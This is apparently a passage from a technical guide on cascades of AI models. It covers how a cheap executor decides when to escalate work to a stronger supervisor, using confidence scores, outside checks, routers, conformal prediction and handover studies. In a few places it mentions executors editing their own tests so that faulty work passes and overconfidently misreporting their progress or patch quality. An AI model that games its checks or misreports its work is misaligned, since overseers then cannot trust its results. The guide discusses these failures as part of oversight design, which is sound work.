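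| Task (measure of quality) | Agreement in meaning | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (accuracy) | 0.843 | 0.823 |
| Summaries (word overlap with a reference) | 0.261 | 0.259 |
| French to English (similarity to a reference) | 0.747 | 0.744 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions (accuracy) | 0.750 | 0.776 |

The advantage on summaries and translation is tiny. On TriviaQA, answers are one to three tokens long and most of the small models know too little, so they disagree constantly and their disagreement carries little information. Soiffer and colleagues also expect the method to fail on program code, where a working program and a broken one can differ by a single character. But the extra models don't have to be good. In translation, a model with 0.5 billion parameters improved escalation decisions for a model three times its size, although the cascade never used the smaller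 model's translations.

Agreement between the cheap models does not reveal the errors they share. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer shared more errors, so an operator who uses agreement as a signal should choose models from different developers.

### The executor's own report

Asking an executor how confident it is costs only a few tokens, but the value of the answer depends heavily on the work.

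*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested five models that searched the web to answer difficult questions from three benchmarks. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at each step. The confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, with a range of 0.74 to 0.92 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It beat every token-probability score in all 15. Perplexity, which is based on the average token probability, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.85 at the last step. Classifiers that combined the stated confidence with four token-probability scores did no better than the stated confidence alone.

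For two of the models, Li and colleagues also compared eight separate attempts at each question, which costs eight times as much. Comparing attempts was less informative than the models' stated confidence on the two web-browsing benchmarks, but more informative on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

Results are much worse on programming tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each finished patch and estimated the chance that it worked.

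| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | AUROC | AUROC when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. With only 100 tasks, the changes in AUROC could be due to chance. All three models now have stronger successors, so an operator should measure the current ones before relying on these figures.

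The difference between the two studies may come from what the models could check. A research agent can compare its answer with the clues in the question. The reviewers in the programming study could read the code but not the test results, and a faulty patch can look sensible. In one case, the reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a patch that added a missing identifier, but the patch failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs had given it 25%, after noticing that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

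A larger model can also judge the executor's answers. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) asked a model whether an answer was correct and compared the probabilities that it would reply "yes" or "no". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama judged its own answers, the cascade was no more cost-effective than switching to the 8-billion-parameter model for everything.

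When the larger model was the judge, the accuracy gained per unit of extra cost more than doubled on easy school science questions and rose by 38% on harder ones, but did not measurably improve on two sets of medical exam questions. Judging costs less than answering because the tokens a model reads are cheaper than the tokens it writes. But the judge has to read every case, which a human supervisor could not do for 6,000 tasks an hour.

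### Leaving the decision to the executor

Many agents decide whether to escalate without producing a score, as Haiku does when it consults Opus. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight models make this decision, using records of human behaviour: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether lenders approved loans, whether readers labelled comments as toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model first predicted the outcome, then saw its prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

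Each case came with a hint from a decision tree, a set of simple rules fitted to the data. The hint might be that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 received a loan. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's threshold by fitting a straight line to its escalation rates at different accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
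| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A value above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its prediction were certain to be right. These figures are rough because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. The threshold does not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious than the smaller one.

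The models' estimates of their own accuracy averaged between 76% and 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The estimates also don't predict the models' escalation thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate and still escalated most of its cases. Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its accuracy on nearly every group of cases, by up to 41 points, so lowering all its estimates would help. That would not work for GPT-5-mini, which sometimes overestimated its accuracy and sometimes underestimated it.

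DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows how often the models' decisions followed that threshold, with the hint still supplied.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
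| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B used the costs only when it could reason before deciding. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini got about one decision in eight wrong.

Fine-tuning worked far better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and escalate if the result exceeds 1. If the hint gives an accuracy of 91% and the cost ratio is 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model should act. The trained model made the right decision in at least 98% of cases in every test, including on the film data, which it had not seen in training.

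The hint supplies the model's accuracy, so these scores show that the model can do the arithmetic, not that it can estimate its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of right decisions fell to about 84%. Even that figure overstates the model's ability, because it averages over cost ratios from 2 to 50. If an error costs 50 times as much as escalating, the threshold is 98%, and any made-up accuracy below that gives the same decision. At a ratio of 4, where the made-up accuracy can change the decision, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

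An operator who wants to use such a model therefore needs another source for the probability, such as the executor's measured success rate on similar past cases. To test whether a model can judge its own accuracy, the operator should withhold any hint and compare the model's decisions with the actual results.

### Outside checks

An outside check doesn't depend on the executor's confidence. For example, a test can run the program an executor wrote, and a validator can check that the lines of an invoice add up to its total. A time limit can catch an executor that is stuck in a loop or has crashed and can't report anything.

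Suppose the fleet's owner adds a validator that rejects 240 of the 600 wrong results each hour and 54 of the 5,400 right ones. Only 18% of the 294 rejected results are right, so the executors should escalate all of them to the supervisor. Of the 5,706 that pass, 94% are right, which is above the threshold of 0.90. Escalating only the rejected results costs $779 an hour, close to the $720 that the fleet achieved with a confidence score, and requires half as many escalations. The owner can then apply a confidence score to the results that passed to look for the remaining 360 errors.

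Most of the work is in writing the checks, since running them usually takes few resources. They cover only what their author thought of, so a check may confirm that an invoice adds up but miss that it is going to the wrong customer. An executor that can edit its own tests can make them pass without fixing the fault, so the tests should be stored where it cannot change them.

Different kinds of task need different time limits. An operator could set each limit at the time within which 99% of past successes finished, which would interrupt about 1% of the tasks that would have succeeded. A time limit does not detect wrong answers that arrive quickly.

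A good set of tests can catch many failures that reviewers miss. In Kaddour and colleagues' programming study, the ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success. The benchmark's tests rejected all of these patches. Few organisations, however, have such thorough tests for new work.

### Novelty and risk in robots

A robot's policy usually produces movements, so the operator has no written answer to check. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduces an early method for robots that learn from a person's interventions. The robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure.

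The novelty score is the variance of the movements proposed by several versions of the policy, each trained on a different random sample of human demonstrations. The versions propose similar movements in familiar situations and more varied ones in unfamiliar situations. A separately trained network measures risk by estimating the robot's chance of reaching its goal from its present position. The network gives less weight to success in the distant future, so its output can rank situations but is not a true probability.

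The two signals cover different failures. Threading a ring over a peg can be difficult even if the robot has seen it many times, so novelty alone would miss the danger. The risk estimate is unreliable in situations unlike its training data. When Hoque and colleagues tested the task in simulation with a person available to help, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials with both signals, in 18 without the risk signal and in 12 without the novelty signal.

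The operator states a budget, such as asking for help in 1% of time steps, and ThriftyDAgger sets each threshold so that 1% of past situations exceed it. Because either signal can trigger a request, the total can exceed the budget. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%, for a total of nearly twice the budget. An operator with a firm limit should therefore divide the budget between the signals.

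Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots each while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average and needed 7.9 interventions. With the next best method that let robots request help, they completed 5.1 tasks and needed 10.0 interventions.

### Conformal prediction sets

Another signal, for robots that follow written instructions, is the number of plausible next actions. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called KnowNo. A language model proposes four next actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. The robot acts if exactly one option reaches a cut-off, and otherwise asks a person. Because the options have single-letter labels, the length and wording of the actions don't distort the probabilities.

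The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to guarantee how often the right option will be included. Suppose a robot's owner has nine past instructions with known right actions, and the model gave those actions these probabilities:

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10

The owner wants the right action to reach the cut-off in at least 80% of new cases. The method multiplies this target by the number of examples plus one and rounds up if necessary. With nine examples, this gives 0.80 × 10 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth-highest probability, 0.35.

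Now someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.80 and the metal one 0.15, only the plastic bowl reaches the cut-off of 0.35, so the robot acts. If they get 0.50 and 0.40, both reach it, and the robot asks which one to use. It also asks if no option reaches the cut-off.

The guarantee depends on the new case being of the same kind as the nine examples. If it is, the probability of its right action is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the other nine. The chance that it comes eighth or higher is therefore 8 in 10, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

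The 80% is an average over all the sets of examples the owner might have collected. With only nine examples, about 7% of those sets would give a cut-off that the right action meets less than 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and a slightly stricter cut-off, so that 99% of sets achieve the target. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest probability the model gave to a right action at any step, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

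In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model arrived at a right plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, which added up the raw probabilities until they reached a set total, needed help in 81% of trials to do equally well. With GPT-3.5, tested without the physical robot, KnowNo also reached the target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases. The guarantee therefore still holds when the score is poor, but the system asks for help more often.

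The guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution, and the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. It limits the error rate across all tasks, including those where the robot gets help. If a robot acts alone on 33% of tasks and all the permitted errors (15% of tasks) happen there, it will be wrong on nearly half of the tasks it handles alone. An operator who cares about silent errors should measure the error rate on those tasks separately.

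### Recalibrating a score

The operator has to convert most of these signals into probabilities before applying the cost rule. Isotonic regression, which Kotte used, can follow a curve of almost any rising shape, but it needs many examples. Platt scaling needs far fewer because it has only two numbers to estimate. It converts a raw score s into a probability with the formula

p = 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)),

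where a and b are the values that best fit the labelled outcomes.

Fanconi and van der Schaar used a version of Platt scaling with only 100 examples. They first stretched the top of the scale, where overconfident models put most of their scores. Raw scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9, which are easier to separate with Platt scaling.

The labelled examples must include cases that the executor kept. Fanconi and van der Schaar let their system adjust its thresholds while running, but it received the right answer only for cases it had passed to a person. Such a system also needs the right answers for a random sample of the kept cases, or it gets no direct information about its silent errors. The operator should test the corrected score separately on each kind of work and refit it when the executor or the work changes.

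Recalibration cannot make a score with a poor AUROC a useful signal. Kaddour and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed its own patches, Platt scaling cut the average gap between estimated and actual success from 42 points to 1. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected estimates would mostly lie near the overall success rate of 35%. A fleet that escalates any patch with an estimate below 0.90 would then escalate practically all of them, and using the small model would save nothing.

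### When the executor is confidently wrong

Suppose 4,200 of the fleet's hourly tasks have the same score, 0.98, and 200 of them are wrong. No threshold on that score can separate the wrong tasks from the correct ones. If the owner keeps all 4,200, the errors will cost $400 an hour. Escalating them all would cost $420 in fees and another $420 for the supervisor's own errors, so the owner is better off keeping them. Recalibration wouldn't change this, because it would only lower the score to 0.95, which is still above the threshold.

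A second signal can help if it depends on something other than the executor's confidence. If a validator rejects 100 of the 200 wrong results and 40 of the 4,000 right ones, escalating those 140 costs $14 in fees and $14 for the supervisor's errors. The remaining 100 errors cost $200, so the total falls from $400 to $228. A second confidence score from the same model would probably help much less, because whatever misled the model the first time is likely to mislead it again.

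### How to choose

Outside checks are the best signal to start with when software can test the work against rules, as with code, forms and calculations. For programming, the evidence for relying on a model's opinion of its own patch is so weak that writing more tests is probably a better use of money than developing a more elaborate confidence score.

When the executor chooses from a few fixed answers or extracts short facts, token probabilities are worth trying first, because they cost almost nothing. Agreement between models suits longer texts better, if the cheap models come from different developers and their combined price is a small fraction of the supervisor's. For research tasks with a definite answer, the executor's final stated confidence is a good candidate once the operator has recalibrated it. A trained predictor makes sense for large volumes of stable work, where the operator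 can collect hundreds of labelled examples and won't have to retrain it often.

Robots that carry out physical tasks need measures of both novelty and risk, and a time limit in case they get stuck. A conformal prediction set suits robots that choose between a few describable actions, especially when the instructions are ambiguous and a person can clarify them with one answer.

When the choice between signals is close, the operator can run them on the same few hundred labelled cases and compare the total cost at each signal's best cut-off, including the cost of the signal itself. Total cost is a better guide than a signal's AUROC for predicting executor failures, which doesn't account for whether the supervisor would do any better. The operator should then test the signal with the lowest total cost on fresh cases.

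## Deciding before, during or after the executor's attempt

An executor can escalate a case before it starts work, partway through, or after it finishes. A later decision rests on more evidence, but by then the executor has done more work that the supervisor may throw away.

The cost rule extends to all three moments if it includes the work still to be done. Suppose that finishing the attempt would cost another r. This adds r to the cost of keeping the case, so escalating is cheaper than finishing when

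p < q − g/L + r/L.

Once the attempt is over, r is zero and the fleet's threshold is 0.90, as before. If an attempt cost 2 cents, the threshold before starting would be 0.91. This comparison leaves out the executor's option to start the attempt and escalate later if it goes badly.

### Before the attempt

A router judges the request alone. To train one, an operator runs each model on a few thousand past requests, records which answers were right, and fits a small model that predicts each model's chance of success from the text of the request. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, prove that the best use of such predictions is to pick the model with the highest value of

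predicted quality − λ × predicted cost.

The operator raises λ until the average cost fits the budget.

RouteLLM (2024) sends each request to either a small model or a large one. It predicts the chance that people would prefer the large model's answer, and uses the large model if that chance exceeds a threshold. It was trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so the training questions didn't need a single right answer.

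Dozens of routers have followed, but they perform similarly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that the top five differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. The best fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of a perfect router, which would always pick a model with the right answer if there was one. One of the simplest methods, which looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, came second overall.

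The routers had mostly learned which models are strong in general. In one benchmark with nine models, questions that at most three models answered correctly made up 14% of the total but 65% of the shortfall. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and more thorough training together raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers may need part of a model's answer as input, as well as the question.

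Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, found that several recent routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did not reliably outperform the best single model used alone. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the benchmark's averages for a pool of small models. The best single model scored 68.0 and the best router 71.9, while using the best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight, would have scored 73.1. An operator who already knows what kind of work each request involves may therefore not need a trained router.

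Long tasks are even harder to judge from their descriptions. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a router on 2,000 programming tasks to predict whether Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on a workstation, would succeed. The router was right on 99.55% of its training examples. On the test tasks it chose Qwen only once, although Qwen alone could solve 29% of the tasks in one benchmark and 70% in the other.

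### After the attempt

A cascade uses the executor's answer to decide whether to escalate, which adds little cost when attempts are cheap. At 2 cents an attempt, the fleet would spend $12 an hour on attempts that end in escalation, while escalating the right 600 tasks saves $480 an hour.

Dekoninck and colleagues show that a cascade beats a router only if seeing the answer greatly improves the estimate of its quality. They also combine the two in a method called cascade routing. It can start with any model, so an ordinary request goes to the executor first, but one that looks very hard can go straight to the supervisor. After each answer, the method updates its estimates for all the models and either stops or picks another.

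The table gives some of their results. Each score is an average quality over a range of budgets, and the "random mix" column shows the score an operator could get by choosing between models at random in fixed proportions.

| Work | Main evidence of quality | Random mix | Router | Ordinary cascade | Cascade routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs, ten models | Real tests, run on each repair | 40.5 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 54.1 |
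| Mathematics and programming, Qwen models | Which of the two the question is | 45.2 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 58.2 |
| Multiple choice, Llama models | Token probabilities | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| Written reasoning, Gemma models | Token probabilities | 54.1 | 58.4 | 56.2 | 59.7 |

The router was useless for software repairs, where it is hard to tell from the description which model will succeed, but very good when one model specialised in mathematics and another in code. The ordinary cascade did badly on repairs even with perfect tests. Because a test only passes or fails, the cascade had to either accept every answer or keep trying models until one passed, even on tasks that none could solve. A cascade that also estimated the next model's chance of success scored 53.2, so most of the gain on repairs came from stopping when another attempt was unlikely to succeed. With token probabilities as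 the evidence, the combined method gained only about a point.

A simpler combination may be enough in practice. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues, 2026) groups similar requests, sends each group to the model with the best balance of errors and cost, and escalates any answer that a quality estimator rejects. On telecommunications questions and competition mathematics, the method was about as accurate as the strong model at a lower cost per token.

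### A running belief in success

An executor can escalate before it finishes a bad answer. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh has the executor estimate the chance that its finished answer will be right and update that estimate after every token. The update could be based on how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. The operator first has to collect attempts with known outcomes and measure how often each level of spread occurs in successes and in failures, because the spread is not itself a probability of failure.

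Each update multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of those two frequencies. Suppose that 60% of attempts succeed, so the starting odds are 1.5 to 1, and that a hesitant token is twice as common in failures as in successes. One hesitant token halves the odds to 0.75, which lowers the belief in success to 43%. A second lowers it to 27%. A confident token that is twice as common in successes would then double the odds, back to 0.75.

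The multiplication treats each token as separate evidence, but one difficult passage can produce a run of hesitant tokens. The executor then counts the same evidence several times, and its belief becomes too strong. An operator can avoid this by training a model to predict success directly from the signal's history.

### Why it pays to wait

The simplest way to use the belief is to compare escalating now with finishing the attempt, as in the formula above, where r is the cost of the remaining tokens. Shaikh tested this rule on 40,000 simulated questions. An error costs $1, an escalation 15 cents and each token 0.2 cents, and a full answer has 40 tokens. The executor would get 60% of the questions right, and the supervisor 90%.

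After the first token, the remaining 39 would cost 7.8 cents, so the threshold is 0.90 − 0.15 + 0.078 = 0.828. The belief starts at 0.60, and for most questions one token does not raise it to the threshold. The executor therefore escalated 62% of the questions after one token and 68% in total, although it would have failed on only 40%.

The simple rule makes this mistake because it leaves out the option of escalating later. Escalating at the start costs 25 cents on average, which covers 15 cents for the supervisor and a 10% risk of a $1 error. Finishing without ever escalating costs 48 cents, so the rule escalates immediately. But the executor could write the whole answer for 8 cents and then escalate only if it looked wrong. If the evidence by then separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the average cost would be 18 cents, or 8 cents for the attempt plus 40% of the 25-cent cost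 of escalating.

In the earlier example, a confident first token raises the belief from 60% to 75%, and a hesitant one lowers it to 43%. Waiting is valuable because it allows continuing in the first case and escalating in the second. It does not raise the belief on average. If these were the only two kinds of token, the average belief, weighted by how often each occurs, would still be 60%.

Choosing when to stop gathering evidence and act is an optimal stopping problem, which the operator can solve by working backwards from the last token. No more evidence will come after that token, so the ordinary cost rule applies there, with a threshold of 0.75 in the simulation. One token earlier, the operator compares the cost of escalating now with the price of one more token plus the expected cost of the best decision after it. Repeating this comparison back to the first token gives a threshold for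 every point in the answer.

| Rule | Escalated | Right answers | Tokens and escalations, per question | Total including errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0% | 60.1% | 8.0¢ | 47.9¢ |
| Always escalate | 100% | 90.1% | 15.0¢ | 24.9¢ |
| Compare stopping now with finishing | 68% | 93.4% | 12.9¢ | 19.5¢ |
| Finish, then decide | 40% | 95.9% | 14.0¢ | 18.1¢ |
| Optimal stopping | 40% | 96.0% | 11.1¢ | 15.1¢ |

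The simple rule costs more than waiting until the end. Under the optimal rule, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last token, when it jumps to 0.75. The executor therefore gives up early only on answers that look almost hopeless. In the simulation, it usually gave up on these within a handful of tokens because the signal was very informative.

Early escalation is right when the executor's work is expensive. If each token cost 2 cents, a full attempt would cost 80 cents, and the optimal rule would be to escalate immediately. An operator therefore can't copy a schedule of thresholds from another system, but recalculating one is easy because it needs no new labelled examples.

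The simulation favors escalation because its supervisor does equally well on easy and hard questions. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failing attempts look exactly like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. An operator watching only the escalation rate might have thought the executor was improving.

### The test with real models

Shaikh then tried early escalation on 257 short programming tasks, with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder as executor and the 7-billion-parameter version as supervisor. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct. The executor solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the supervisor 80.9%. The supervisor solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the executor failed, so even perfect escalation could reach only 83.3%.

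The belief came from a simple statistical model of the running averages of three token-probability signals. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. The signals themselves separated successes from failures less steadily. Between about a quarter and half of the way through, they were much the same for both, and for a while they indicated slightly higher confidence for failures. A rule that used only the latest tokens would have gone wrong there, but the running belief still included information from earlier tokens.

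With a threshold of 0.5, the executor escalated 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Early escalation reached 75% accuracy with 14,841 generated tokens, 30% fewer than the 21,273 needed when deciding after the executor had finished. Early escalation's total was also slightly less than the executor would have generated by finishing every task alone, because abandoning answers partway saved slightly more tokens than the supervisor added.

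The saving in money could be larger or smaller than the saving in tokens, because the count treats a token from the 7-billion-parameter model as equal to one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and leaves out the tokens the supervisor has to read. The supervisor's answers also came from separate attempts at the original tasks, so the test did not cover taking over a half-written program.

The evidence is limited in other ways. It comes from one pair of old, small models, one benchmark and one random seed, and answers averaged only about 60 tokens. Shaikh used the same threshold throughout each answer, so the optimal schedule has not been tested on a real model. The method also requires token probabilities while the executor is still writing.

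### Handing over a long task

An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, such as editing files or searching the web, and each step changes what the next model has to work with. Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-Switch*, add up signs of trouble over the whole run, including repeated actions, invalid commands and stalled progress. Their system hands the task to the larger model for good when the product of two estimates reaches a cut-off:

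(chance that the larger model can do the task) × (chance that the trouble so far justifies a handover).

The first estimate prevents the handover of tasks that the larger model would probably fail too. For training, Lei and Huang ran both models on every task from the beginning. When only the larger model succeeded, a third model read the smaller one's failed run and marked when a handover would have been useful and the task was still recoverable.

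One study compared several points at which to decide whether to escalate, using 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation and 67 data-analysis tasks. The small model had 9 billion parameters and the large one 27 billion. The study measured compute as the number of calls to each model, weighted by the model's size.

| When the system decides | Household tasks solved | Cost | Data-analysis tasks solved | Cost |
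|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (small model only) | 12.7% | 102 | 59.7% | 13 |
| Before the task | 33.6% | 213 | 67.2% | 30 |
| Once, after a few steps: continue, or restart with the large model | 35.8% | 206 | 67.2% | 28 |
| At each step, with control returning afterwards | 31.3% | 168 | 67.2% | 24 |
| When enough trouble has accumulated | 45.5% | 165 | 73.1% | 20 |
| Never (large model only) | 50.7% | 231 | 68.7% | 39 |

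Waiting for trouble to accumulate before escalating did better than the other learned rules and cost less. The evidence is solid for the household tasks, but the lead in data analysis is only four tasks and could be due to chance.

The evidence from programming agents is less encouraging. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through 500 software repairs and gave the new model the full record of the work so far. The results below cover only the tasks still running at the switch.

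| Arrangement | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.7% solved, $0.40 | 58.7% solved, $0.06 |
| Small model, then large model continues | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Small model, then large model restarts | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |
| Large model only | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |

Letting the large model continue the small model's work recovered less than half of the large model's advantage in both families. For the Claude models, it also cost more than having the large model start from scratch. Ganz and colleagues suspected that the small model's wrong turns misled the large one, and the result depends on how much of the record the large model receives. They switched at fixed points, without waiting for signs of trouble, so many of the interrupted runs would have succeeded anyway, and a well-timed switch might do better.

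The result also depends on the kind of task. On web-research questions, the larger GPT model recovered 96% of its advantage when it took over, and the earlier searches saved it about three steps. Even on these questions, continuing cost more than restarting.

### When the executor judges its own progress

In *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the executor decides when it is stuck. The large model plans the task, then the small model takes over as executor. At every step, the small model writes a short reason and a verdict, true or false, on whether it is making real progress. If the verdict is false, the large model works on the task until it makes progress or reaches a step limit, then returns control to the small model. The limit rises by two steps with each additional consecutive "false", so a persistent difficulty gets a longer intervention.

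| Models and task | Small model | AgentCollab | Large model | Speed compared with large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B and 38B, Chinese web research | 18.3% | 33.9% | 34.6% | 1.36 times |
| Pangu 7B and 38B, expert mathematics | 8.0% | 21.1% | 23.3% | 2.31 times |
| WebSailor 7B and 32B, Chinese web research | 14.2% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1.50 times |
| WebSailor 7B and 32B, expert mathematics | 11.3% | 13.3% | 14.0% | 1.29 times |

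The Pangu system came close to the large model's accuracy on both tasks. When the large model did only the planning, accuracy on web research was 24.6%, so much of the gain seems to come from the large model's later interventions. Gao and colleagues measured speed on their own hardware, and the savings on a commercial provider's fees could be quite different.

The method depends on the small model reporting its progress accurately. The small model wrongly reported progress in about 3% of checks with Pangu and 7% with WebSailor, but it corrected at least 95% of these mistakes at the next step. Checking every fifth step instead of every step made the WebSailor system slightly faster on web research, at 1.59 times the large model's speed, but lowered accuracy from 22.5% to 19.4%.

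These low error rates fit the finding that models' stated confidence is informative in web research. The method may work much less well in programming, where Gao and colleagues did not test it. Kaddour and colleagues found that models could barely tell their working patches from their broken ones.

### Starting with the supervisor

Li, Jiang and colleagues reverse the usual order by having the capable model start every task and a cheap one finish it. After each step, a separate 2-billion-parameter model checks the record for three signs that the hard part is over: a working draft exists, tests or other checks have given useful feedback, and only a narrow problem remains.

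On one programming benchmark, Kimi K3 alone solved 73.5% of the tasks at $4.73 each. When it handed over to Qwen 3.8 27B, the pair solved 72.6% at $1.28 each, with the locally run Qwen counted as free. The average saving over 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks was 66%, but accuracy fell by at least 5% of its original value in 10 of the 22 combinations. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 68.1% to 60.2% when Qwen finished its work on the same programming benchmark.

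The capable models were poor judges of when to hand over, so an operator who wants this arrangement needs a separate detector. Given written instructions describing the three signs, Kimi K3 handed over none of 113 tasks, GLM-5.3 handed over six, and GPT-5.6 Sol handed over all of them but saved only 30%.

It also needs a supervisor with far more capacity. If the fleet's supervisor took 20 seconds to start each task, the same time it takes to handle an escalation, 6,000 tasks an hour would require at least 34 copies running in parallel. That is possible with a model, at extra expense, but hardly with people.

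### Which moment suits which work

For short questions, deciding after the attempt is a sensible default, because the attempt is cheap and the answer gives better evidence of whether to escalate than the question does. A router is worth adding when the type of request largely determines which model should handle it, or when users can't wait for two models to answer in turn. Operators who run their own models and can read token probabilities could also try stopping the executor's attempt early, starting with one low threshold.

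Long tasks justify checks along the way, since a full attempt can cost more than the supervisor's help. For web research, the executor's progress reports are a reasonable trigger for escalation. For programming, failed tests and repeated actions are probably better triggers. The operator should also compare letting the supervisor continue the executor's programming work with letting it restart. If the supervisor has the capacity, giving it the task from the start may be better than either option.

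The executor should decide whether to escalate just before any irreversible action, however well the task has gone so far. Waiting is useful only while escalation can still help, and it can't help once a payment has left the account or a database has been deleted. The moment before such an action is like the last token in Shaikh's simulation, so the low thresholds that suit the middle of a task no longer apply. The executor should instead use the full cost rule, with the harm that particular mistake would cause. It can do all the reversible work first, such as preparing the payment, so that the supervisor has something specific to approve.

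## What the supervisor receives and what it may do

Before an executor can escalate a case, the operator has to decide how much of it the supervisor will handle. The supervisor may answer one question, such as whether two invoices are duplicates, while the executor does everything else. It may give advice on how to proceed, which the executor can reject. Or it may take over the work, as the large model does in a cascade. This choice determines what the executor has to send, how much a slow reply matters and who can catch a mistake.

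### The handover step by step

Suppose one of the fleet's executors is matching payments to invoices and finds two invoices that fit the same payment. If the supervisor only answers or advises, the handover has five steps:

1. The executor saves its work and starts its fallback, which here means holding the payment.
2. It sends the question, the work so far, the results of any database searches and the reason it stopped.
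3. The supervisor reads this and replies.
4. The executor compares the reply with its own evidence, then acts on it or asks again.
5. The executor carries on with the task and records the question, the reply and what it did next.

In a takeover, the supervisor does the work itself instead of following steps 3 and 4. If the executor will finish the task, the supervisor also has to tell it what has changed.

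Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes the product behind the pairing of Haiku and Opus. The executor requests advice without writing a question. Anthropic's server then sends the supervisor the full record, including the original instructions, every earlier step and result, and whatever the executor has written so far. The supervisor has no tools, so it cannot open a file or run a test that the executor overlooked. It returns only its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens, and the executor continues the task.

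If the supervisor is overloaded or takes too long, the executor receives an error message and continues without advice. This is reasonable when the executor is writing a draft, but not when it is making a payment. Operators who want payments held until the supervisor replies have to program that separately. Mistakes can also be difficult to investigate, because operators receive the newest Opus model's advice only in encrypted form. If they want to read the advice, they can use the older Opus 4.8 as the supervisor.

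### What re-reading costs

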